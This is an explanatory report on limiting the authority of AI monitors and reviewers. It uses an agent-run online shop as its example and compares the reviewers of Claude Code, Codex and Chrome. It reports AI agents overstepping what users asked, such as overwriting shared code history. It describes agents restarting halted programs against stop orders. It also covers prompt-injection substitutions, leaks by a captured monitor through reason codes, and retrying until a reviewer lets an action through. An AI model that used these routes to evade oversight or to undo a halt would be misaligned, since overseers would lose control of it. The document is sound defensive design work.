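The separation can also weaken over time. If a routine check has already flagged the official, the second combination needs two agents instead of three. If the program is also already labeled critical, the continuity agent can restart it without the other agents. For this reason, the shop should make approvals and emergency permissions expire and require someone other than the holder to renew them.

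Dividing policy writing among offices can create a similar blind spot. In the model, four offices each approve one emergency policy. No single policy allows the stop to be defeated, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations do, because they contain at least one of two dangerous pairs. The policies in each pair come from two offices, so an office that reviews only its own policy can't see the danger. Somebody has to review the whole set, preferably someone who can't change it alone.

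#### Keeping a halted program stopped

Sahoo and Shenk next consider what officials need to recover. They need independent evidence of what is running to see that the program has restarted, because the official record still shows the stop order in force. They also need an independent recovery identity, an emergency login separate from the ordinary one, so that they can issue a new order even if an agent has revoked their usual access. With both, they can stop the program again, but the continuity agent can also restart it, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

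To end the cycle, the officials must also revoke the permission to restart, either before or when they halt the program. Otherwise, the program may restart before the permission is revoked. Without that permission, the continuity agent can't restart legitimate programs either. A rule against restarting this program or any copy of it, which no agent can override, disrupts other work less. But it works only if agents refuse to restart anything when they can't check the rule, and if the system keeps reliable records of which programs are copies.

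In the shop, whoever halts the payments agent should, in the same step, block the deployment system from restarting it. The block should also prevent the system from starting a new agent with the same bank access under a different name. Lifting the block should require two people.

Sahoo and Shenk recommend that no single office control lasting stops, the independent evidence and the recovery identity. They describe the recovery identity as a "new high-value target" and say it is useless without the independent evidence. Someone who steals it gets a login that works when all others have failed and that the ordinary security system can't revoke. They suggest giving it a narrow purpose, requiring several people to use it and keeping a tamper-evident record of each use. The shop's emergency account could, for example, halt agents and restore last week's settings, but not make payments or register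 suppliers.

The researchers worked out this theoretical model by hand, without running any agents. They chose the agents' rules themselves, so the figure of 10 groups out of 31 isn't an estimate of how often real systems have the problem. The first combination is still plausible, because Kubernetes and similar systems have controllers that automatically return programs to a declared state. The second depends on a flag cancelling a lawful order, an assumption the researchers acknowledge making in their scenario.

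### Delay, cost and deadlock

Separating every duty for every action would be slow and expensive. The shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day, but only about ten are supplier payments. A second review of those ten would take little work, even if a person did it, whereas a second review of every order lookup would mostly add delay.

Suppose that an attacker who can force approvals would cost the shop $1 million, and one who can only block payments would cost it $100,000. With a 5% chance of capturing each reviewer and a tenth of captures hitting all of them, the expected losses per year are:

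| Approvals needed | Loss from forced approvals | Loss from blocked payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| 2 of 2 | $7,000 | $9,300 | $16,300 |
| 2 of 3 | $10,900 | $1,100 | $12,000 |

Adding a second reviewer saves about $38,700 a year, enough for many model calls but perhaps not for an extra employee. Adding a third saves another $4,300. If half of all captures affected both reviewers instead of a tenth, the loss from forced approvals when both must approve would rise to about $25,600, so the owner should pay to make the second reviewer different from the first before paying for a third.

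Requiring every monitor's approval also makes outages more frequent. If two monitors are each available 99.9% of the time and payments need approval from both, payments stop for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with just under nine hours for one monitor. If approval from any two of three monitors were enough, payments would stop for less than two minutes a year, assuming the outages were independent. They would stop for longer if the monitors shared a vendor or a network.

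People can cause longer deadlocks than machines. If restarting the payments agent requires both the owner and the accountant, it can't restart while the accountant is on a long flight. The two might also disagree about whether the danger has passed. Sahoo and Shenk list a "risk of paralysis" as the main drawback of giving several institutions a veto, and suggest keeping such vetoes narrow and limited in time. In the shop, a third authorised person would cover absences, and the owner could agree in advance which tests an agent must pass before it restarts.

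An emergency bypass removes the separation of duties if one person can use it for any action. An attacker could cause a deadlock to make someone use the bypass, much as an attacker can cause an outage to reach a weaker backup check. A bypass is safer if it covers only reversible actions and reports each use to someone who can't use it.

A small shop may not have enough people to divide the duties. If the owner and one employee do everything, a rule requiring two people can't be met when either is away, and the employee may find it hard to refuse the boss. The shop can give some of the duties to outsiders. The bank can hold the list of registered suppliers and telephone the owner before adding one, and an outside accountant can keep a copy of the logs. Neither has to judge the agents' work, and an attacker who takes over every computer in the shop would still have to get past both.

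## Designs that give the monitor less authority

An organization that can't divide duties among enough people can still limit what its monitor can do. Least authority means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it as "least privilege" among eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

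The principle is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows exactly what a task will require. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed for the user's request, but they acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. An agent asked to sort out a complaint might have to look up one order or refund five. A monitor's needs are easier to list. To stop a bad payment, it must be able to see the proposed payment and some evidence about it, and to refuse it.

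Saltzer and Schroeder also advised minimizing the mechanisms that all users depend on. The shop's single monitor is such a mechanism. If each agent had its own monitor, an attacker who captured one monitor would gain power over only its agent. The benefit would be smaller if all three monitors ran on the same model.

### A ranking by what capture allows

Each design in the table below has its own powers and those of the designs above it. The last column compares each design with those below it.

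| Design | What a captured monitor could do in the shop | Protection the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Stay silent about a forged invoice, raise false alarms, leak what it reads | Stopping a payment before the money leaves |
| Veto only | Block good payments and security fixes | Cutting off an agent that keeps trying |
| Tighten permissions, never widen them | Leave an agent unable to work until someone restores its access | Allowing a justified exception |
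| Approve one exact action, with a token that expires | Let through a harmful action that an agent proposes and the system would otherwise refuse | Correcting a mistaken proposal |
| Modify within fixed limits | Cause harm inside the limits, with no mistake by any agent | Repairs that fall outside the limits |
| Act freely | Take any action that any of the three agents may take | None |

The largest change comes between tightening and approving. From the fourth row on, a captured monitor can cause a payment that the shop would have refused without a monitor, which it can't do in the first three designs.

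Fixed limits can still greatly reduce the damage a captured monitor can do. Suppose the monitor is allowed to change each payment by up to $100, and there are ten payments a day. An attacker who captured it could add at most $1,000 a day, compared with $500,000 if the monitor could raise every payment to the maximum. The enforcement point has to apply the limit, because a limit written in the monitor's own instructions stops working when someone captures the monitor.

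Reporting is the safest power to grant, but its value depends on where the record is kept. Saltzer and Schroeder compare protection that reveals a break-in without preventing it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in, but will damage the cabinet. They add that in a computer, a clever attacker can undo the damage and hide the break-in. A monitor that only reports should therefore send its reports to a server where it can't edit them.

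The ranking is by how much an attacker can make happen, which doesn't always match the cost to the shop. Blocking an urgent security fix could cost far more than approving a bad $150 refund.

### Shrinking permissions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an agent's permissions as a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session, such as reading confidential files and sending messages outside the company.

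When one agent gives work to another, a program outside the language model combines the first agent's scope with the scope that the second agent's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

For example, suppose the shop's payments agent is allowed to look up orders and pay suppliers. It starts a helper whose role allows looking up orders and emailing suppliers. The helper can only look up orders, because that is the only action allowed by both the payments agent's permissions and the helper's role. Prohibitions accumulate, so the helper must obey the payments agent's forbidden pairs as well as its own.

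An intersection contains only what both sets share, so no agent can have a permission that the agent before it lacked, however long the chain. Spending limits work similarly. If the payments agent has used $30,000 of a $50,000 limit, the helper starts with that $30,000 already counted. Muruaga proves this for a single chain. If the payments agent started two helpers, the shop would need one running total for both, or each could spend the remaining $20,000.

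The same rule can restrict a monitor. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a security layer beneath AI agents in which the permissions in force are

S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

where the developer sets the first, the company running the agent sets the second, and a check on the current situation sets the third. A monitor that controlled only S_ctx could take permissions away but never add any. If an attacker captured it and made it return every permission, the agents would have S_dev ∩ S_ops, exactly what they would have had without it.

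AgentKernel uses digital signatures to stop anyone from widening the permission sets later. A central registry signs an identity card for each agent, which lists the maximum permissions that agent can ever have. Before one agent can start another, the kernel, a trusted program outside both agents, checks that the new agent's permissions fit within those on the first agent's card. The new agent's card expires no later than the first agent's, and revoking a card also revokes every card that descends from it. An administrator's policy can't grant permissions beyond the signed limit. The design also uses Linux controls to stop a dishonest tool from opening files or connections outside its allowed list.

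Zou and colleagues have not yet measured AgentKernel's speed or its resistance to attack, so the case for it rests on its design. That design also creates a new target, the registry's signing key. Anyone who stole the key could forge cards for any agent, which Zou and colleagues call "catastrophic" for the identity system. Two of the checks inside the trusted part use language models, and the researchers suggest looking for ways to do without at least one of them.

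Muruaga tested a working system by supplying the attacker's tool call directly and recording whether the system let it succeed, so the results did not depend on whether a model resisted the attack. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, is a standard set of prompt injection tests.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
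| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Stealing data took two steps, reading and sending, and the system forbade that pair. Most of the direct harm got through because it took a single action that the agent was allowed to take. The lists of forbidden pairs have to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also split the steps between two sessions, since the system tracks earlier actions only within a single session.

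The checks took less than a millisecond, but the share of tasks completed across 949 AgentDojo runs fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. In the banking tests, which are closest to the shop's payments, the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% with approvals.

### Approvals that fit one action

An approver is safer if its approval works for one action only. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system that achieves this. In the shop, it would work as follows:

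1. The payments agent proposes paying a supplier $4,200 for invoice 88.
2. A gateway, which the agent can't alter, adds the identity of the agent and the session, then writes all the details in a fixed format.
3. The gateway computes a digest, a short code derived from those details and a secret key. Changing one digit of the amount produces a different digest.
4. A policy engine checks the payment against the shop's rules and issues an approval for that digest.
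5. The executor, the only program that can reach the bank, recomputes the digest from the payment it is about to send. It pays only if the digests match, the approval is recent and nobody has used it before.

The digest prevents anyone from using the approval for a different payment. Because payments with identical details have identical digests, the executor's record of used approvals is what prevents the same payment from going out twice.

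Ma and Schmid assume that nobody compromises the policy engine. If the shop's monitor took over the engine's job, the gateway should give it the digest but not the secret key. A compromised monitor could then approve a bad payment proposed by the payments agent, but it couldn't produce a valid approval for a payment it invented itself.

SecureClaw refused all 25 direct attacks on its approval process, such as altered requests and reused old approvals, and accepted all 4 legitimate attempts. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds.

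SecureClaw also limits a refusal to a reason code and a suggested next step from a fixed set of templates, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. In a sample of 50 test cases, these suggestions raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded. Templates would suit the shop's monitor too, because a captured monitor limited to a list of codes couldn't instruct the payments agent to use a new account number.

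### Capabilities

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. The capabilities that Hardy preferred are narrower, since each is what Saltzer and Schroeder call "an unforgeable ticket" for one named object. A refund could work like this:

1. A customer complains about order 1182. The shop's order system gives the support agent a capability to refund up to $200 on that order, to the card that paid for it.
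2. The support agent asks the payments agent for a $150 refund and attaches the capability.
3. The payments agent forwards both to the enforcement point without adding any permission of its own.
4. The enforcement point checks that the capability is genuine and covers this refund, then sends the money.

Suppose a stranger emails the support agent a forged $48,000 invoice. The support agent has no capability for supplier payments to attach to its request, so the enforcement point refuses the request even if neither agent detects the forgery. The payments agent can't become a confused deputy because it never uses its own permission on another agent's behalf. This works only if the payments agent has no general credential it could use instead.

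The stranger might still persuade the support agent to use a capability it holds, but would gain at most a refund on one order. Theft is another risk, since a simple ticket works for whoever has it. Ma and Schmid address this in SecureClaw, which gives agents reference IDs in place of private data. Each ID works only for a particular user, session and set of destinations, and expires after a set time.

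The monitor needs no capabilities. It can examine a request and refuse it, but its approval grants no permissions beyond those in the attached ticket.

### Rules about where information came from

In mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that individual users and programs can't override. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system of this kind for agents. It labels each tool with attributes such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between them and compares each new tool call with a list of forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside material to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity.

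No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. There is less evidence that SEAgent protects groups of agents. In one demonstration, a malicious search agent asked a smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the request because it traced it back to the search agent.

In one set of tests, the system wrongly blocked 2 harmless tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. With its memory component on, the system averaged 68.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent, and took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 on a task with one tool.

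SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, because users soon complain if a designer forgets to permit something, but nobody may notice a forgotten prohibition until an attacker takes advantage of it. SEAgent can also ask the user about a suspicious action, and one of the answers creates a permanent exception, so a single careless click can weaken the rules.

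Like Conflux, the rule against outside material would block payments prompted by genuine invoices, unless the shop based payments on its own purchase orders.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps outside material away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside material and returns specific pieces of information, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. (CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities", but they are labels on data, not tickets that grant access.)

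If the shop's owner asked such a system to pay invoice 88, the plan might be to read the invoice, extract the account number and send the money. Hidden instructions in the invoice couldn't add a second payment, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice, but they could still change the account number. Ji and colleagues demonstrated such an attack by asking CaMeL to give a homeowner's daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. Text hidden in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so the attacker got access.

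CaMeL's policies are meant to catch such substitutions. But a policy that rejected any ID taken from a message would also have rejected the daughter's real ID. To tell the real ID from a substituted one, the system needs a source the attacker can't write to, such as a list of family members or, in the shop, of registered suppliers.

Reports of CaMeL's usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with its policies switched on. Some tasks in that test required the agent to read an untrusted file and then act on its contents, which strict policies forbid, and this helps explain the difference.

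CaMeL also uses more input and output than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output for the median task. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model hasn't seen any output when it writes the code to process it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, considers this a modest, one-time job.

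#### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require something to happen later. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. For the shop's deployment agent, a rule could be

Always(fraud check off ⇒ Eventually(fraud check on))

A program would trace the possible paths through the plan and reject it if any path left the fraud check off. It would then give the planning model an example of the failure so it could fix the plan. The method may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't guarantee that a plan will finish, so a captured monitor that stopped the agent halfway could still leave the fraud check off.

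### The Rule of Two applied to a monitor

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

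An agent with all three needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The shop's original monitor has all three, since it reads invoices, sees customer records and can rewrite payments. The owner could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | Change to the monitor | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It sees only a few fixed fields from each invoice | Clues in the wording |
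| Sensitive access | It sees no customer records and holds no credentials | Comparisons with a customer's history |
| Power to change things | It can only refuse, using fixed reason codes | Exceptions and repairs |

Meta's examples are assistants and coding agents, so applying the third property to a monitor takes some judgement. An approval that releases a payment clearly changes something. A refusal also affects what happens, but it can't send money or data to an attacker, which is the kind of harm the rule mainly addresses. A monitor that can only refuse meets the purpose of the rule, as long as it can't write free text that leaves the shop.

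Meta hopes oversight agents might eventually provide the supervision that an agent with all three properties needs, but for now it prefers people and traditional software controls. An oversight agent would often have to read the same untrustworthy material as the agent it supervised, so the rule would apply to it too.

The rule is about prompt injection. It wouldn't protect the shop from a malicious update to the monitor, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

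### The shop's monitor, rebuilt

These mechanisms can be combined so that the monitor needs very little authority to stop a bad payment. The work divides among four components:

| Component | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader (a language model without tools) | The invoice | Fill in a form with the supplier, order number and amount |
| Rule checker (a short program) | The form, the proposed payment, the purchase order and the supplier list | Refuse a payment that breaks a rule |
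| Monitor (a language model) | The form, the proposed payment and past payments to that supplier | Refuse, using one of eight reason codes |
| Enforcement point (a short program) | The proposed payment and both answers | Pay if neither has refused |

The supplier field accepts only names from the shop's list and the other two accept only numbers, so nobody can hide instructions in the form. The enforcement point takes the account number from the supplier list, so an invoice with new bank details has no effect. Each answer applies to the digest of one payment and expires after ten minutes.

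If an attacker captures the monitor and makes it accept everything, the forged $48,000 invoice still fails because it has no purchase order. An inflated invoice fails if it exceeds the order amount. The only extra payments the attacker can get through are those that the rules allow but the monitor would have refused, and that money goes to registered suppliers. If the attacker makes the monitor refuse everything, about ten payments a day go to the owner for a decision, which is a nuisance but manageable.

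A captured monitor could also leak information through its choice of reason code, if the attacker can see the codes. With nine possible answers, each answer carries about 3.2 bits, so ten payments a day carry about 32 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so it could leak in two days. The monitor should therefore have no access to card numbers, even though it can't send messages.

This design moves the risk to the supplier list and the purchase orders, since anyone who can change both can still steal money. Adding a supplier or changing its account number should therefore require two people.

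The deployment agent's monitor has to read code, which a form can't replace, so it should have no credentials or network access and should only be able to refuse. The shop's ordinary tests should run whether or not the monitor objects.

### Speed, repairs and unforeseen cases

A monitor that can only refuse single actions may be too slow to stop a series of them. Suppose a misled support agent tries to issue a fraudulent $200 refund every minute, the monitor recognises half of them, and the owner takes 30 minutes to respond. About 15 refunds get through, costing $3,000. If the monitor could suspend the agent after two refusals, an average of two refunds would get through first, costing $400.

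The power to suspend an agent is therefore worth granting, because it only tightens permissions, but an attacker could misuse it by capturing the monitor or provoking false alarms. The shop could limit each suspension to an hour and require a person's approval for a second one on the same day. A captured monitor could then suspend each agent for only an hour a day, although it could still refuse individual actions.

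The need for repairs is a stronger reason to give a monitor more power. If a harmful code change goes live at night, a monitor that can only refuse later changes can't stop the harmful one from staying live until morning. The shop could let the monitor trigger one fixed repair, restoring the previous version of the website, without letting it choose or write the code. An attacker could abuse even this power, since the previous version might contain a flaw that the latest one fixed. The deployment system should refuse to restore any version the owner has marked as unsafe. The case for more power is weaker for payments, because even a monitor that can act freely usually can't recover money that has left the bank.

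The most serious objection to fixed rules is that they can't anticipate everything, and the test results support it. All four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw on AgentDojo stayed within its policy. In three, the policy allowed the action but the attacker had chosen the recipient or other context, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong item. Of the 18 attacks that got past Muruaga's system on AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task.

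A language model monitor may recognise some of these cases, which is a good reason to keep one in the design, but it needs only the power to refuse. For example, if a registered supplier sends two invoices for the same delivery under different order numbers, the rule checker may accept both, but the monitor can notice the similarity and refuse the second.

Legitimate exceptions are harder to handle, because a monitor that can only refuse can't allow them. When a supplier changes banks after a merger, someone has to update the list before the shop can pay. If one payment in twenty needs attention, the owner has to review one every two days, which is manageable. A company that makes 10,000 payments a day would have 500 a day to review, and its staff would probably start approving them without much thought.

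Such a company might reasonably let a monitor approve small exceptions, with a monthly limit on the total. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and advised careful review wherever a design departs from one. They also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly. A design that blocks much ordinary work does not meet that standard, and its users may switch it off.

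## The authority held by three deployed AI reviewers

Users may switch off a reviewer that gets in their way, so vendors have to decide how much it should refuse and how much information it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made different choices for Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review and Chrome's User Alignment Critic. Chrome's critic reviews an agent that can shop, fill in forms and move between websites in a user's browser. None of the three reviewers can rewrite or start an action, so an attacker who took control of only the reviewer would still need the agent to propose something harmful.

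All three products change often. The table below is based on Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026, OpenAI's from May 2026, and Google's posts from December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer, so some of its details may have changed.

| Question | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
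| What can it decide? | Whether most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project may run | Whether an action may cross the sandbox's limits | Whether each action the browsing agent proposes may run |
| What does it read? | The user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file | The conversation, tool calls, tool output and the request | Metadata about the proposed action |
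| What tools or credentials does it have? | None described | Read-only checks | None described |
| What happens when it fails? | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run | Not stated |
| What happens when it keeps refusing? | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, the user decides | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn | The agent can return control to the user |
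| Who can change its policy? | Users, administrators and Anthropic | Users, administrators and OpenAI | Not stated, but presumably Google |

### What each reviewer decides

Claude Code applies fixed rules before it consults the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. It blocks any action that a user's or administrator's rule denies. Most file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of helper agents, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

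By default, the classifier doesn't decide whether to run some of the most destructive commands, such as deleting the user's whole home folder. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user instead, and denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes. The program that detects these commands can miss some, but even a compromised classifier can't approve any that the program detects.

The classifier works in two stages:

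1. It gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
2. If the answer is yes, the classifier reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully. Its second answer is final.

Careful reasoning reduces false alarms but costs more to run, so Anthropic uses it only on actions that the first stage flags. The classifier also has to check a helper agent's task before the helper starts, because the helper receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, and every later step could then look authorised. When the helper finishes, the classifier can attach a warning to the final report but doesn't withhold the report.

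Auto-review has a narrower job because it sees only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. These levels would offer little protection against a captured reviewer, which could rate a critical action as low-risk.

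In Chrome, a Gemini model called the planner reads web pages and proposes each step. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model called the critic, also built with Gemini, that checks whether the step serves the user's goal. If the user asked for a T-shirt, the critic should approve adding one to the shopping cart and veto opening the user's email.

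Chrome limits the agent to a list of websites relevant to the task. When the planner wants to visit a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether Chrome should add it to the list. This variant can therefore expand what the agent may reach, while the critic itself can only approve or refuse a step.

### What each reviewer reads

Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of tool calls from a session before passing it to the classifier. It removes the prose because an agent could use it to argue that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a file was the agent's to delete. It removes tool results, such as the contents of web pages and files, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. The classifier rarely needs these results, since an action like sending passwords to an unknown website is unsafe regardless of what the agent has just read.

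The drawback is that the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes cancelling job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Showing it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

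Claude Code also tells the classifier whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and a company can add notes to a tool's results for the classifier to read. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions often kept in the project. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier take its rules from the project's settings files, because someone who supplied the project could use them to add exceptions. That person could also use CLAUDE.md to influence the classifier's judgement, but not to lift its absolute prohibitions.

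Codex's reviewer reads much more. According to OpenAI, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their output, and can look up missing context. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It could use the tool output to check where the job number came from, but text written by outsiders can also reach it. This reviewer arguably has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, because it reads untrustworthy material, may see private files and can release an action from the sandbox.

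Chrome's critic receives the least information of the three reviewers. It sees metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Parker accepts that this leaves the critic with less context, but argues that approving or rejecting one action is also a simpler job.

A page can still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner has read the page and its proposal determines the metadata. If a page misled the planner about whom to pay, the metadata might describe a payment on the right website for a plausible amount. CaMeL, which partly inspired the critic, has a similar difficulty with substituted details. Chrome also asks the user to confirm a purchase, which is therefore an important second check, provided that the user reads the request.

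No published test isolates the effect of these choices. Anthropic's comparison comes closest and supports showing the reviewer less, but it measured overreach by the agent and used only Anthropic's classifier.

### The published error rates

The vendors produced most of the available figures themselves, and several come without a sample size.

| What the test measured | Result | Sample | Who produced it |
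|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions that auto mode blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic |
| Overreaching actions that auto mode missed | 17% | 52 real cases | Anthropic |
| Attempts to leak data that auto mode missed | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic cases | Anthropic |
| Attacks that auto mode missed | 12%, later 7% | Synthetic, size not given | Apollo Research ran the tests and Anthropic published the result |
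| Requests that Auto-review approved | 99.1% | Real requests inside OpenAI, number not given | OpenAI |
| Overreaching actions that Auto-review missed | 9.7% | Synthetic, size not given | OpenAI |
| Prompt injection cases that Auto-review missed | 0.7% | Synthetic, size not given | OpenAI |
| Errors by Chrome's critic | None published | | |

The 17% figure comes from nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more precise, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Both figures describe a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rates may be better or worse.

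The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreaching that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which the request doesn't cover. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

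#### The price of fewer false alarms

The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions overreaches. In 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would miss about 7 of the 100 overreaching ones and block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would reduce the harmless actions blocked to about 400 but raise the misses to 17. This is probably a sensible trade for a coding assistant. The online shop makes only about ten supplier payments a day, and each can lose $50,000, so its owner should prefer the stricter first stage alone for those payments.

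Even with both stages, only about one refusal in six would be correct in this example, so a refusal is weak evidence that an agent has gone wrong. False alarms alone could also explain the refusal rate that Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 26 reviewed actions per session, the same share of sessions would include a refusal even if no agent ever overreached.

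#### Testing by Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

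On these unseen attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks matters most because it suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it received. The 7% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, where most dangerous actions are mistakes rather than attacks. Adversarial testing still finds misses by both the Claude Code and Codex reviewers.

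#### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues calculated the approval rate of about 99% from requests that users had approved, so it shows that the reviewer rarely refuses what people allow. This is a measure of convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

The researchers used synthetic cases in their safety tests because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own work. The reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

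In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful sessions. A session counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than refusing the action that does the damage.

Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate for overreaching isn't comparable to auto mode's 17%. OpenAI wrote its test cases, while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions, and each company decided for itself what counted as overreaching.

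#### A shared test

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which found that no attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. The test also covered Codex, where 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on.

The comparison provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks almost never worked on those Claude models without it. With permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160. In the Auto-review tests, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer. Auto-review seems to have cut successful attacks by about 69%, but full access also removes the sandbox, so some of the reduction may come from the sandbox. The test used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

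### Missing verdicts and repeated refusals

Both coding products fail closed, which suits a reviewer whose approval grants access. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's turn. If the server doesn't offer reviews for a session, Claude Code sends the action to a separate classifier instead of running it unchecked.

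Codex blocks the action if it can't prepare the review, run it or read the answer. A timeout also blocks the action, but Codex reports it separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might mistake the timeout for a refusal and abandon a good plan.

A limit on refusals matters because an agent that keeps trying may eventually get something through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Real attempts at the same goal are similar, so the actual chances are probably lower, but they still rise with each attempt.

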